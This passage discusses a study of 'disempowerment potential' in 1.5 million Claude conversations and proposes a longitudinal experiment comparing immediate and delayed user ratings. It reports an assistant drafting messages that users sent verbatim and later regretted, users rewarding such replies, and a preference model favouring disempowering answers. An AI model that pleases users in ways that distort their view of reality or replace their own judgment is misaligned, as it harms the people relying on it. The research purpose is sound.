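In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and academia (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. An automated system flagged conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. The researchers call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person believed or did afterwards.

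Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a potential to distort reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Some users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, apparently sent its text almost word for word, and came back for the next message, continuing for 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Each reply did what the user asked, so a rater who read one exchange at a time might see little wrong.

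Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Some who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it, writing that the words had not been their own or that they should have trusted their intuition. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher.

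These results fit the claim that immediate ratings can reward harm, but they don't prove it. People choose whether to leave a rating, and someone who relies heavily on a chatbot may rate it highly whatever it writes. The expressions of regret come from users who returned to the conversation, so they don't show how common regret is. Sharma and colleagues also say some people may simply want to defer to an assistant. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the model, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

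### Asking users again after six months

A study that followed the same people over time could show how reliable their immediate ratings are. Volunteers would use an assistant for decisions with delayed results, such as planning their finances, choosing a course or resolving a conflict at work. Before starting, they would write down what they wanted to achieve and what they would regret. They would rate each conversation when it ended, then again after a week and after six months, with the transcript in front of them.

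Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of two assistants built from the same model, one trained on immediate ratings and one on delayed ratings. Both would need safety checks during the study, since one of them may learn to please people in ways that harm them. CollabLLM's study with real users could not answer this question because it ended when participants finished writing.

The study should distinguish the reasons a rating might change. Before the second rating, half of the participants would see a full record of the assistant's tool calls. If their ratings fell further than those of the other half, the first ratings were inflated because participants had not seen all of the assistant's work. If ratings also fell within six months in the group without the record, that would suggest that the consequences of the assistant's work affected them.

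Changed preferences are harder to detect because a user whose wishes have shifted may remain satisfied. Independent reviewers who had never used the assistant could compare each outcome with what the participant originally said they wanted. If participants were satisfied but reviewers found that the outcomes conflicted with those original aims, the assistant might have changed what people wanted. A comparison group that made similar decisions without an assistant would show how much people's aims change anyway. Someone would still have to decide which changes were welcome.

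If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.3, similar to those in the shopping study, a difference of 0.2 points would be twice its standard error with about 340 people per group. That would be too few people to detect harm to a small minority. If 2% of users were worse off by two points, the average would fall by only 0.04 points, and each group would need about 8,500 people to meet the same threshold. Recruiting more people from populations that seem vulnerable would be more practical, but the researchers would have to guess in advance which populations those are.

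The comparison would also have to be repeated after each major round of training. In the shopping study, immediate ratings tracked true utility for one chatbot but not for the other, so a link measured before training may not hold afterward. If the link held in models trained on immediate ratings, developers could keep using those ratings, which are plentiful and cheap. Otherwise, they would need verdicts that take months to arrive, while a system like Cursor's replaces its model every few hours.
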